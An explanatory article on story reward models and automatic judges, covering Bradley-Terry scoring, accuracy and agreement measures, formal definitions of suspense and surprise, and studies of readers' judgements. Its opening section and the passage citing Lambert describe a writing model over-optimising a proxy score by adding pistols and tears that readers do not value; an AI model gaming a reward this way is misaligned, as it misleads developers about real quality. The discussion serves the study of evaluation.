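# Reward models and automatic judges for suspense, surprise and story quality

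## What story reward models do, and how their accuracy is stated

A story reward model is a program that gives a piece of fiction a score meant to approximate readers' preferences. Developers use the score to choose among drafts, or to train a language model to write drafts that score higher. Most of these models score overall story quality. Related automatic measures each measure a single effect, either suspense or surprise. Suspense is a reader's uncertainty about an outcome that matters to them, and surprise is their response to an event that departs from what they expected.

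In an invented mystery, a widow's will disappears from a locked study, and the story has two possible endings. In the first, the niece who reads to the widow every evening turns out to have the will, and an attentive reader remembers that she skipped two pages of the novel she was holding in the opening scene. In the second, a burglar nobody has mentioned bursts in with a shaking pistol and confesses in tears. An automatic judge gives the first ending 6.8 out of 10 and the second 8.1. A developer then trains a writing model to raise that score. The model writes a batch of endings for each of many mysteries, the judge scores them, and each training step makes endings like the high scorers more probable. The endings improve if the score tracks readers' reactions. But if the score depends on details like pistols and tears, the model learns to add more of them, and its score rises even if readers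 don't like the endings any better.

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models evaluating fiction tend to reward urgent wording and explicit emotional labels without checking whether the story really withholds anything. The first thing to establish about a judge is therefore how closely it agrees with readers. Researchers report this agreement in several units that cannot be converted into one another.

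### Why stories have no answer key

A program can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against tests. Developers call training on these right-or-wrong results reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) credits it with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Fiction has no comparable signal, because one prompt can lead to countless good stories, as *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) points out. A program could confirm that the niece had the will, but not that anyone found the revelation satisfying.

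Readers' preferences are still not arbitrary. Fein and colleagues cite psychological work from 1982 in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked prose and poetry. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, cite more recent evaluations in which annotators agreed poorly. These findings can both be true, for different readers and texts. How accurate a judge can be therefore depends on whose preferences it has to match and how much those people agree with each other.

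### Judges, reward models and preference pairs

The cheapest tool is a language-model judge, a general model prompted to score or compare texts without being trained for the task. EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a widely used public benchmark, works this way. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, marks each story on 22 criteria, and the benchmark combines the marks into a score out of 100. Other judges compare two stories and pick the better one. Fein and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the stories, because language models tend to favour a story because of its position in the prompt.

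A reward model, by contrast, is trained on people's preferences. Its training data consists of preference pairs, each with two texts for the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. In one pair from LitBench, the prompt asks for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the preferred text, a woman sings to thunderous applause, bows, then opens the "microphone", pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the rejected one, God and Satan fight for years until Satan wins and smears God's blood over the white walls of an asylum. The label came from upvotes on Reddit, where users had posted both stories. Li and colleagues instead had professional screenwriters label more than 4,000 pairs.

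Reward models come in two designs. A scalar reward model scores each story separately with a single number. Fein and colleagues built theirs by adding to an existing language model a layer that converts its internal representation of the text into a score, then training the whole model. A generative reward model reads both stories and writes a verdict, either just "A" or "B" or an analysis followed by a choice. Li and colleagues prefer the generative design, arguing that a single number cannot convey a story's several dimensions or the reasons for a judgment. Xia and colleagues also use the term "generative reward model" for general models such as GPT-4o that are prompted and used without preference training.

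### Turning preferences into scores

A preference label gives an order and no magnitude. To get from labels to scores, most developers of scalar models use the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a statistics paper of 1952. If story A has score rA and story B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is 0.69, so the model's estimated probability that a reader prefers A is 69%. The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's actual choice. If the reader preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the reader preferred B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over thousands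 of pairs. Each pair pushes the preferred story's score up and the other's down, and the push is stronger the more wrong the model was.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a reward model's score means nothing on its own. The formula also treats disagreement between readers as noise around one common scale. If half of all readers love a story's twist and the other half hate it, the best the model can do is give that story the same score as the story it is compared with, as it would for two stories that nobody can tell apart.

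### Selecting drafts and training writers

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a score. The writing model generates n texts for one prompt, and the developer keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the writing model. Xia and colleagues tested reward models this way on roughly 100 premises, with 16 stories for each from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Annotators ranked all 16 stories to show where each reward model's pick stood.

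Reinforcement learning trains the writing model by trial and reward. The model produces an output, receives a number for it, and shifts towards outputs that scored higher. Lambert (2025) describes the usual three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling texts from it and rating them with the reward model. He calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that the writing model can over-optimise it.

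A scalar reward model's score can be used directly as the reward in training. A generative reward model produces only comparisons, so Li and colleagues convert these into rewards. For each prompt, the writing model produces a group of continuations, and the program picks one at random as a reference. Every other continuation gets +1 if the reward model ranks it above the reference and −1 if not. Training then raises the probability of continuations whose reward is above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. A middling continuation can get either reward, depending on whether the reference is weak or strong.

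The *Survey* points out that developers fit reward models to comparisons between existing texts but then use them to steer models that write new ones. A reward model that compares existing texts accurately may still steer the writing model badly.

### Counting correct choices

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the judge's choice matches the label. Random choice would score 50%. Xia and colleagues use a harder format in their benchmark, StoryRMB, which has 1,133 sets of one preferred story and three rejected ones. The judge succeeds on a set only if it gives the preferred story the highest score, so random choice would score 25%.

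Accuracy on pairs and accuracy on sets of four are easy to confuse, but guessing would score 50% on pairs and only 25% on sets of four. In the 2026 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the label on 73% of LitBench's pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 66.3% of StoryRMB's sets of four. GPT-4o's score is lower but further above chance, by 41 points compared with 23. This doesn't show which model judges better, because the stories and labels differ. Reports of accuracy should also give the size of the test set. On 500 pairs, the size of Li and colleagues' test set, pure guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of trials.

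### Comparing rankings and verdicts

When readers have ranked a whole list of stories, researchers use rank correlation to compare the judge's ranking with theirs. Kendall's τ (tau) is the number of pairs of stories that the judge orders as the readers do, minus the number it orders the other way, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's ρ (rho) is based on each story's positions in the two rankings. With n stories and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a story's two ranks. Because d is squared, one badly misplaced story lowers ρ more than several small swaps do. Both measures range from −1 for a reversed order, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for a perfect match.

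Sui and colleagues had five expert annotators rate six generated stories for narrative tension, then compared the ratings with an automatic measure based on how often a model's predictions of the ending fail. Spearman's ρ was 0.657. The measure and the panel ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of stories the same way, which gives a τ of about 0.47. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because 63 of the 720 possible orders of six stories would give a ρ at least that high, so chance alone would do as well about one time in eleven. Somewhat in the measure's favour, all four disagreements were between stories to which it had given close scores.

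Cohen's kappa (κ) is for verdicts that fall into categories, such as "this predicted ending matches the real one" and "it does not". Raw agreement misleads when one verdict is common. If 90% of predicted endings fail to match, a judge that answers "no match" every time agrees with readers 90% of the time and has told them nothing. Kappa subtracts the agreement that luck would produce, given how often each side uses each verdict:

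κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

The lazy judge's observed and expected agreement are both 0.9, so its kappa is 0. Sui and colleagues had three annotators label 600 predicted endings. Their model judge, Qwen3-8B, matched the majority verdict on 68.3% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.362. Two annotators agreed 70.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.395. The researchers treat this as the reader ceiling, the most any measure could reach given how much readers disagree. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a majority verdict is more consistent than one person's.

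A high correlation does not guarantee a high kappa. A judge that marks every story two points too low has a perfect correlation with readers but may never give the same mark as they do. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language-model judges in general, applied both tests in turn to 54 judges. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with one another. Human agreement on that material was high, with a kappa of 0.801, roughly double what Sui and colleagues found for story endings.

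### Separating groups and ranking within them

A fairly high correlation can also arise for the wrong reason. In the invented example below, three of the six stories come from a literary magazine and three from a language model.

| Story | Source | Readers' mean rating (of 10) | Judge's score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Magazine | 8.6 | 81 |
| B | Magazine | 8.1 | 88 |
| C | Magazine | 7.5 | 79 |
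| D | Language model | 5.2 | 52 |
| E | Language model | 4.6 | 47 |
| F | Language model | 4.1 | 58 |

The judge agrees with readers on 12 of 15 pairs, or 80%, with a τ of 0.60 and a ρ of 0.77. It agrees with them on all nine pairs that set a magazine story against a generated one, but on only three of the six pairs whose stories come from the same source, which is no better than chance. A developer who used this judge to pick the best generated story would get F, the one that readers liked least. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both compare drafts by one writer for one prompt, so they rely only on the ability to rank stories from the same source, which this judge lacks. Treating a relation between groups as a relation within them is known as the ecological fallacy.

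*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 general chatbot prompts, with four answers to each. GPT-5 was prompted to score each answer from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts (74% in the judge's scores, 81% in the reference scores), because every model answers some prompts poorly. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its picks captured 21% of the quality gain that a perfect selector would have made over a random one.

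Ties caused part of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties. In Landesberg's example, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice is random and the expected quality falls to 0.74. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare two answers directly, ties dropped from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. But this test involved choosing between two answers rather than four, and 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier.

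*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a benchmark of story evaluation, reports separate correlations for individual stories and for the systems that wrote them. Much of the newer evidence still compares groups of stories. Sui and colleagues fault EQ-Bench's judge because it gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 and fiction from *The New Yorker* 78.6, an order they find implausible given how the magazine selects and edits its fiction. The magazine ranks first on their own measure, which is how often predictions of a story's ending fail. They failed 76.5% of the time for its stories and 63.0% for stories by ten leading language models. Training a writing model would require ranking generated stories against each other, and their direct evidence from readers for that is a panel's ratings of six stories.

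## What suspense and surprise are, and how they become numbers

An author can use the same events to keep readers anxious or to astonish them, so a developer who wants to reward suspense must first distinguish it from surprise. Psychologists separate the two by what the reader knows at each point in the text. Economists later expressed both as formulas based on the reader's changing estimates of the outcome.

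### What the reader knows, and when

Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Stories Are to Entertain*, distinguish the order in which a story's events happen from the order in which the text presents them. They took this idea from literary theorists such as Meir Sternberg. In their example, a sniper waits outside a house, Charles walks to the window, and the sniper kills him.

For suspense, the text mentions the sniper first. The reader knows of a danger that Charles doesn't, and each step he takes prolongs the wait for the outcome. For surprise, the text leaves out the sniper without hinting that anything is missing. Charles crosses the room, the window breaks and he falls dead, and the reader has to reinterpret the scene. For curiosity, the text starts with the dead man and the broken glass, so the reader knows something happened earlier and wants to find out what.

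Brewer and Lichtenstein tested this by stopping readers at fixed points and asking for ratings. The University of Alberta's *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)* summarises one test story, in which a district attorney starts a 20-minute drive home with a bomb in his car set to go off in ten minutes. In stories designed for suspense, the ratings climbed steeply and then dropped at the outcome. In stories designed for surprise, they jumped when readers learned the withheld information. Readers preferred stories that raised one of these feelings and then resolved it.

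Brewer and Ohtsuka (1986), in *Story Structure and Reader Affect in American and Hungarian Short Stories*, collected similar ratings for 12 published stories. They split each story into five parts and had seven to nine students read it. In Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", a town gathers for a draw, and only the last part reveals that the townspeople will stone the winner to death. That part scored 5.1 out of 7 for surprise, the highest of any part in the study, and readers liked "The Lottery" best. But a Ray Bradbury story with no hidden twist had the highest average surprise over a whole story. Brewer and Ohtsuka attribute this to the unexpected things its Martian setting brings to every part. A measure that averages surprise over a whole text could therefore reward a strange setting as much as a well-prepared twist. Suspense and empathy were the best predictors of how much readers liked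 a story.

A typical detective story relies on curiosity, because it opens after the murder and holds back at least one crucial fact until near the end. Bermejo-Berros, Lopez-Diez and Gil Martínez (2022) studied 94 people and concluded in *Inducing narrative tension* that curiosity also triggers and organises suspense and surprise. The three feelings are harder to separate in a novel than in a five-sentence example.

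### Uncertainty, stakes and ways of escape

*Dramatis* (O'Neill and Riedl, 2014) reviews earlier definitions of suspense and notes that most combine uncertainty with stakes. By these definitions, neither a coin toss between strangers with nothing at stake nor a death that everyone sees coming is suspenseful.

Gerrig and Bernardo (1994) add a third idea in *Readers as problem-solvers in the experience of suspense*. They argue that readers search for a way out on the hero's behalf, and feel suspense as the ways out become fewer or worse. In one of their examples, from *Casino Royale*, James Bond has a gun at his back, and Ian Fleming raises possible escapes and then closes them off. In seven experiments, Gerrig and Bernardo varied how many escapes a hero in grave danger seemed to have. When readers believed there were fewer, they reported more suspense, but their estimates of the hero's chance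 of escaping hardly changed.

This result is hard to explain with any measure based only on the probability of the outcome, because suspense changed while that probability stayed about the same. Readers may have assumed that Bond survives every book, no matter how few ways to escape the text gives him.

O'Neill and Riedl built a program, Dramatis, on this account, with one important change. Dramatis looks for a single plan, the escape that a reader would think most likely to succeed, because a program cannot list every possible plan in a complicated story, and they found no evidence that readers can either.

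The program reads a story as a list of actions in formal logic, each with its preconditions and effects. After each action, it compares the story so far with a library of typical situations, such as a spy at a bar, to predict a bad outcome, such as poisoning. It then searches for a plan of actions that would break one of the conditions the bad outcome depends on. It gives each action in the plan a number, which is lower when a reader could easily recall the people and objects involved. The sum of these numbers is the suspense score at that point. If Bond has been poisoned and the text has just mentioned an antidote, the score is low because a reader could easily recall the antidote.

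To test Dramatis, O'Neill and Riedl adapted scenes from three films and wrote a second version of each that they expected to be less suspenseful. Thirty-two people read both versions of each scene. Dramatis scores a whole scene by the area under its suspense curve.

| Scene | Readers who found the original more suspenseful | Readers' ratings of the original and altered versions (of 7) | Dramatis scores for the original and altered versions |
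|---|---|---|---|
| *Casino Royale* | 31 of 32 | 5.59 and 3.23 | 20,526 and 7,468 |
| *Rear Window* | 18 of 32 | 4.90 and 4.73 | 4,176 and 1,170 |
| *Harry Potter* | 23 of 32 | 4.83 and 4.14 | 27,428 and 16,293 |

Dramatis put all three pairs in the same order as the readers, which guessing would do one time in eight. The match on *Rear Window* means little, because readers split almost evenly. Dramatis did no better than chance at comparing versions of different scenes, ordering six of the 12 pairs as the readers' ratings do. This may be partly because the area under the curve grows with the length of the scene, which would matter less when choosing between drafts of the same scene.

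The test also gives little evidence about whether the memory model is necessary. O'Neill and Riedl removed it, so the score depended only on the number of steps in the escape plan. The simplified program still ordered *Casino Royale* and *Harry Potter* correctly, and it gave the two versions of *Rear Window* almost the same score (53.5 and 53.3), which is arguably closer to what readers felt. A bigger practical obstacle is that someone has to translate each story into logic for Dramatis and supply its library of situations.

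### Suspense on a second reading

Film fans say they still find action films suspenseful after several viewings, but if suspense requires uncertainty, people who already know the ending should not feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Suspense* calls this conflict the paradox of suspense. Hoeken and van Vliet (2000) gave the fans' reports some experimental support in *Suspense, curiosity, and surprise*, finding that a story could evoke suspense even in readers who knew how it ended.

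Philosophers have tried to resolve the paradox by rejecting one of the claims that create it. Gerrig proposes that absorbed readers momentarily forget what they know, so they are uncertain. Christy Mag Uidhir discusses two other proposals. Robert Yanal denies that people feel suspense on a repeat encounter, and argues that they mistake some other emotion for it. Aaron Smuts denies that suspense needs uncertainty, and argues that it arises when certain desires are frustrated. On his view, someone rereading the sniper story could feel suspense because they want to warn Charles and can't.

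If Gerrig is right, an automatic measure that simulates a first-time reader also works for rereaders, because they temporarily share that reader's ignorance. If Yanal is right, the measure is sound but rereaders' ratings are a bad test of it. If Smuts is right, no calculation from uncertainty can fully capture suspense, although uncertainty might still correlate with it on a first reading. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing measures on readers who don't know the story. They need to take the same care with language models, whose training data may include famous stories and their endings.

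### Suspense and surprise as changes in belief

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, define both effects by how a reader's beliefs move. Suppose the reader assigns a probability to each possible outcome and revises it after every scene. Surprise is the size of the latest change in these probabilities. Suspense is the expected size of the next one. In their notation, μt is the probability of an outcome after scene t:

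surprise at t = Σ(μt − μt−1)²

suspense at t = Et[Σ(μt+1 − μt)²]

Σ sums over all possible outcomes, and Et averages over everything that might happen in the next scene, weighting each possibility by how likely the reader thinks it is.

Suppose a hero has a 90% chance of living, and the next scene will determine whether he does. If he lives, the probability of life rises by 0.1 and the probability of death falls by 0.1, so surprise is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If he dies, each probability changes by 0.9, so surprise is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. Suspense before the scene is the average of these two values weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Suspense is the same whichever way the scene ends, but surprise is much greater if he dies.

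If the hero's chance were 50%, suspense would rise to 0.5, the most that two outcomes allow. If the chance stayed at 90% but the next scene could reveal nothing about his fate, suspense would be zero. The definition differs here from the plain uncertainty account, because the reader is equally unsure in both 90% cases. It also seems to differ from what Brewer and Lichtenstein's readers felt. In the car-bomb story, the minutes before the timer runs out can be tense even if nothing in them changes the driver's chances. Under the formula, those minutes have no suspense unless the reader thinks something might happen in them, such as the driver finding the bomb.

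#### Pacing and twists

Before adding up suspense or surprise over a whole story, Ely and colleagues also pass each scene's value through a function that grows more and more slowly. Their baseline version uses the square root, which gives the hero's scene a suspense of 0.42, and a surprise of 1.27 if he dies or 0.14 if he lives.

Taking the square root of each scene's suspense makes the total depend on pacing. Without the square root, any story that starts with the hero's chances at 90% and ends by revealing his fate has the same expected total, 0.18, however the author spreads out the news. With it, settling everything in one scene, as a spoiler does, gives the smallest possible total, 0.42. Spreading the same uncertainty over nine scenes, each with a suspense of 0.02, gives nine times 0.14, or about 1.27.

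The most suspenseful way to release information keeps suspense constant and settles the outcome only in the final scene. A twist is always possible before then, and twists become rarer but larger as the end approaches. The most surprising way has many small reversals and sometimes reveals the outcome early. Ely and colleagues compare the suspenseful pattern with soccer, where goals are rare and each can change the likely winner sharply, and the surprising one with basketball, where the score keeps changing. A writing model that maximised suspense would therefore produce differently shaped stories from one that maximised surprise.

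A late twist works because readers believed the earlier clues, so an author who aims for surprise also needs their trust. If all her books had a last-page twist, rational readers would stop believing her clues, and their beliefs would hardly change until the last page. Ely and colleagues point out that a publisher who rejected her books without twists would make the remaining ones less surprising. A developer who kept only the drafts with the biggest twists would do much the same thing.

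#### What the formulas leave to others

The basic formulas don't account for stakes. Ely and colleagues suggest multiplying each outcome's term by a weight for how much the audience cares about it, but someone has to choose the weights. They add that very high stakes can spoil the entertainment, as when someone is waiting for news of a surgery. The formulas also square the changes, so good and bad news count equally. A hero who had a 10% chance of surviving and lives produces the same 1.62 as one who had a 90% chance and dies.

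The evidence for the definitions comes mostly from games. Li, Bramley and Gureckis (2021), in *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense*, tested the suspense formula with a task based on blackjack and found that it helped explain what people felt. Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019), in *Unscripted drama*, analysed television audiences for English Premier League soccer across almost 50,000 minutes of play. Suspense and surprise partly explained how many people were watching, as did a third quantity they call shock, which is the gap between the current odds and the odds before the match. Shock can be large even when each surprise is small. If a hero's chances fall from 90% to 10% in eight equal steps, each step produces a surprise of only 0.02, but the total change is large.

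A program can calculate the odds in blackjack from the rules, and estimate them in soccer from thousands of past matches. For stories, which have no such rules or records, Ely and colleagues suggest paying people to read a mystery and guess the murderer after each chapter. Neural measures of suspense instead take the probabilities from a language model's predictions.

### Why an unlikely ending is not yet a good surprise

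In the invented mystery about the widow's missing will, suppose a reader thinks there is a 79% chance that the lawyer has it, a 20% chance that the niece does and a 1% chance that an unknown burglar does. The formula (without the square root) gives a surprise of 1.26 if the niece has it and 1.64 if the burglar does. The burglar scores higher because he was less likely, even though nothing in the story prepared the reader for him. Ely and colleagues' example avoids this case because their imaginary mystery writer introduces every suspect at the start.

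The niece's ending has post-dictability, meaning it makes sense in hindsight. Once readers learn that she has the will, they understand why she skipped two pages in the opening scene. The burglar's ending explains no earlier detail. So a measure based only on how unlikely an event was can't distinguish a good twist from an arbitrary one.

Bissell, Paulin and Piper (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Evaluating Narrative Surprise in Large Language Models*, asked what makes an ending surprising to readers. They took 30 mystery stories by amateur writers from the website Reedsy and cut each one where the author begins to answer its central question. Each story then had four endings, 120 in total: the author's own, two from GPT-4o (one written after it had seen two examples), and one from Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model. Four students with experience in literary studies rated every ending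 from 1 to 5 on six criteria. They also picked the most and least surprising ending for each story, which Bissell and colleagues call ranked-choice voting.

The authors' own endings won 58 of the 120 votes for most surprising, or 48%, compared with 25% by chance. GPT-4o's endings got 34 votes when it was given examples and 24 when it wasn't, and Phi-3-mini's got 4. Agreement among the students was moderate, with a Kendall's W of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1.

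A regression then estimated how each criterion related to winning a vote. The odds ratio is the factor by which one extra point on the five-point scale multiplies an ending's odds of winning.

| Criterion | What a high rating means | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiatoriness | The ending reveals an earlier event that caused the mystery | 0.352 (0.117) | 1.42 |
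| Post-dictability | The whole story makes sense in hindsight | 0.283 (0.133) | 1.33 |
| Predictability | A typical reader could have foreseen the ending | −0.496 (0.124) | 0.61 |
| Valence | The ending is good for the protagonist | −0.263 (0.118) | 0.77 |
| Importance | The ending matters to the protagonist | 0.256 (0.159) | 1.30 |
| Immutability violation | The ending contradicts a fixed fact of the story's world | 0.053 (0.133) | 1.05 |

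The first four were statistically significant. Predictability had the largest effect, with each extra point cutting an ending's odds by 39% (Bissell and colleagues write 60%, which doesn't match their coefficient). But by these estimates, making an ending one point less predictable slightly lowers its odds if it also becomes two points less post-dictable, because the first change adds 0.496 to the log-odds and the second subtracts 0.566.

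One story in the study shows the difference. A British agent learns that a KGB spy who wore a red scarf has been murdered, then sees a red scarf in his colleague's car. In the author's ending, the colleague is a double agent who killed the spy because she had defected. In GPT-4o's ending, the spy is alive, and she and the British agent have known each other all along. Both endings are unexpected, but only the author's explains the scarf. Bissell and colleagues often saw GPT-4o's endings introduce new backstory that didn't fit what had come before.

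The negative coefficient for valence means that readers found endings more surprising when they were bad for the protagonist. The belief formulas don't account for this because they treat good and bad news alike.

The votes were for the most surprising ending, so they don't show which ending readers enjoyed most. The same four students gave the ratings and cast the votes, and a student impressed by an ending may have rated it higher on several criteria. The regression compared different endings of the same story but had no term for the writer. Phi-3-mini's endings received 87 of the 120 votes for least surprising, so some of the apparent effect of post-dictability may come from the difference between a weak writer's endings and everyone else's. That part of the effect would not help a developer choose among drafts by one model.

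## Collecting readers' judgements to measure against

Bissell and colleagues' findings about mystery endings come from four students, and other readers might have voted differently. To test an automatic measure, researchers have to decide which readers to ask, what to ask them and when, and what form the answers should take. Disagreement among readers also limits how well the measure can do, because it can't match all of their answers.

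### Lay readers, writers and editors

The choice of readers can reverse a result. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) asked 60 people and 60 language models to write a creative story of at most five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Three groups of judges then rated the stories without knowing who wrote them. The experts were two graduate psychology students with creative-writing experience, the lay readers were 96 people from an online panel, and the model judges were Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.

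| Judges | Creativity of people's and models' stories (of 5) | Surprise in people's and models' stories (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 and 2.33 | 3.20 and 1.68 |
| Lay readers | 2.45 and 3.65 | 2.21 and 2.96 |
| Language models | 2.41 and 4.26 | 2.01 and 3.74 |

The experts rated people's stories as more creative and more surprising, while the lay readers and the language models rated them lower on both. The experts' creativity ratings rose mainly with how much a story's content differed from that of other stories on the same three words. Lay and model ratings fell as the content became more unusual, and rose with the number of different words in the story. So a developer who checked these three language models only against the lay readers would think they were good judges, even though they disagree with the experts.

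Expert and general readers can disagree about which writing is better. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 people with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) from leading American writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were only prompted, the MFA readers judged the model's excerpt better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers about 57% (chance is 50%, and both figures are converted from the study's odds ratios). The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned model's excerpts, the MFA readers 58% of the time and the general readers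 70%.

The MFA readers had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own. They may have favoured a style that their programmes teach, but they later preferred the fine-tuned model, so simple loyalty to human writers is unlikely to explain their earlier judgements.

Experts also tend to agree with each other more than general readers do. On the quality of the prompted excerpts, kappa was 0.41 among the MFA readers and 0.08 among the general readers. A developer therefore needs fewer experts to get a stable answer, but that answer may be wrong for a product aimed at the general public.

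Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why published comparisons of human and machine fiction contradict each other. They combined five datasets, covering 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and how much its emotional tone varies. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two texts that person preferred, then grouped the readers by which features mattered most to the predictions. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. The other, mostly critics, editors and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes in emotional tone.

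Preference for the machine's texts ranged from 57.6% in one dataset to 2.2% in another, but the texts differed as well as the readers. In the first dataset, business students compared film synopses by a small model with synopses by ordinary people. In the second, professionals compared stories from 2023-era models with fiction from *The New Yorker*. Each reader judged texts from only one dataset, so the two profiles may partly reflect the texts they read. Chakrabarty and colleagues' design gives stronger evidence that readers differ, because both groups saw the same pairs.

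### Overall preference or felt suspense

Asking readers which story they prefer overall covers everything they care about, which suits a general reward model. It is a poor test of a suspense measure, because a reader may prefer the less suspenseful story for its jokes or its prose. Asking how much suspense they felt is a fairer test, but a measure that passes it may still give high scores to stories that readers don't enjoy.

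How suspenseful readers find a story is only loosely related to how much they like it. *Different routes to liking* found that most readers liked a story more when it was more suspenseful, but some were indifferent to suspense or disliked it. In *Thrilling News Revisited*, a study of news stories, felt suspense correlated with appreciation at 0.36 for one story and 0.50 for another. Squaring those figures suggests that suspense accounted for about an eighth of the variation in appreciation for the first story and a quarter for the second.

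In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, Xie and Riedl (2024) used Gerrig and Bernardo's account of suspense to build a method for having ChatGPT write stories in which the hero tries one way out after another and each fails until the last. Ninety people compared these stories with ones that ChatGPT wrote from a plain request for suspense, judging both suspense and enjoyment. They found the story written with this method more suspenseful in 84.9% of judgements and less suspenseful in 11.8%, with the rest ties. They enjoyed it more in 67.9% and less in 19.4%. Using the suspense judgements alone to estimate enjoyment would therefore have overstated how much the method improved it.

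The wording of the instructions also affects readers' judgements. Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, found in a pilot that people associated the word "suspense" with murder mysteries, so they asked about "dramatic tension" instead. They also told readers to take the character's perspective, partly to increase agreement among them. That instruction may reduce suspense that depends on the reader knowing more than the character. In Brewer and Lichtenstein's sniper story, for example, the suspense depends on the reader knowing about a danger that Charles doesn't, and a reader who fully adopted his perspective would lose it.

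Readers may not judge qualities independently even when asked about each one separately. Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts rated stories for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness, and the correlations between these ratings ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. The stories may have been similarly good or bad on all four, or the experts may have based all four ratings on one overall impression. A measure that matched their surprise ratings would match their effectiveness ratings almost as well, so the match would be weak evidence that it detects surprise in particular.

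### During the story or after it

Asking readers once, after the ending, doesn't interrupt their reading. It is also the only way to learn whether a twist makes sense in hindsight. But a single answer can't show where the suspense rose, and a strong or weak ending may affect how readers remember everything before it.

Wilmot and Keller took 200 stories of 25 to 75 sentences from a Reddit writing forum and had five paid workers read each story. After each sentence, the worker marked whether the tension, compared with before, was much lower, lower, the same, higher or much higher. Wilmot and Keller chose relative judgements because these are easier to make while reading. They then added up each worker's marks to get a curve for the whole story.

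This produces far more data per story, but adding up relative marks makes most curves climb, because the workers reported an increase 38% of the time and a decrease only 12% of the time. Two climbing curves will correlate to some degree even if the readers disagree about which scenes were tense.

*Confronting a Paradox* collected absolute ratings of suspense after each of a story's twelve passages. The average rose from 3.32 at the first passage to 5.57 at the ninth, a gain of about 2.2 points. The standard deviation between readers at each of those passages was about 2 points, nearly as large as the gain. Ratings at most passages were higher on a second reading, so mixing first-time readers with rereaders would distort the averages.

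Interrupting readers changes how they read, which these figures don't measure. A reader who has to answer a question after every sentence reads more slowly and perhaps more analytically, and looks for tension throughout because the next question will be about it. Stopping readers at a few chosen points, as Brewer and Lichtenstein did, disturbs the reading less but gives a coarser curve.

### Ratings, pairs and rankings

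Ratings suit long texts because the reader judges one at a time. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of long-form writing by small models, used them because comparing two long pieces would have been much more demanding. The average of its two annotators' scores had a reliability of 0.54, where 1 would mean no random error. But readers use rating scales differently, and a strict reader's 3 may mean the same as a generous reader's 4. *POLARIS* converted the overall scores into wins and losses, which removes that problem as long as both scores in a comparison come from the same person.

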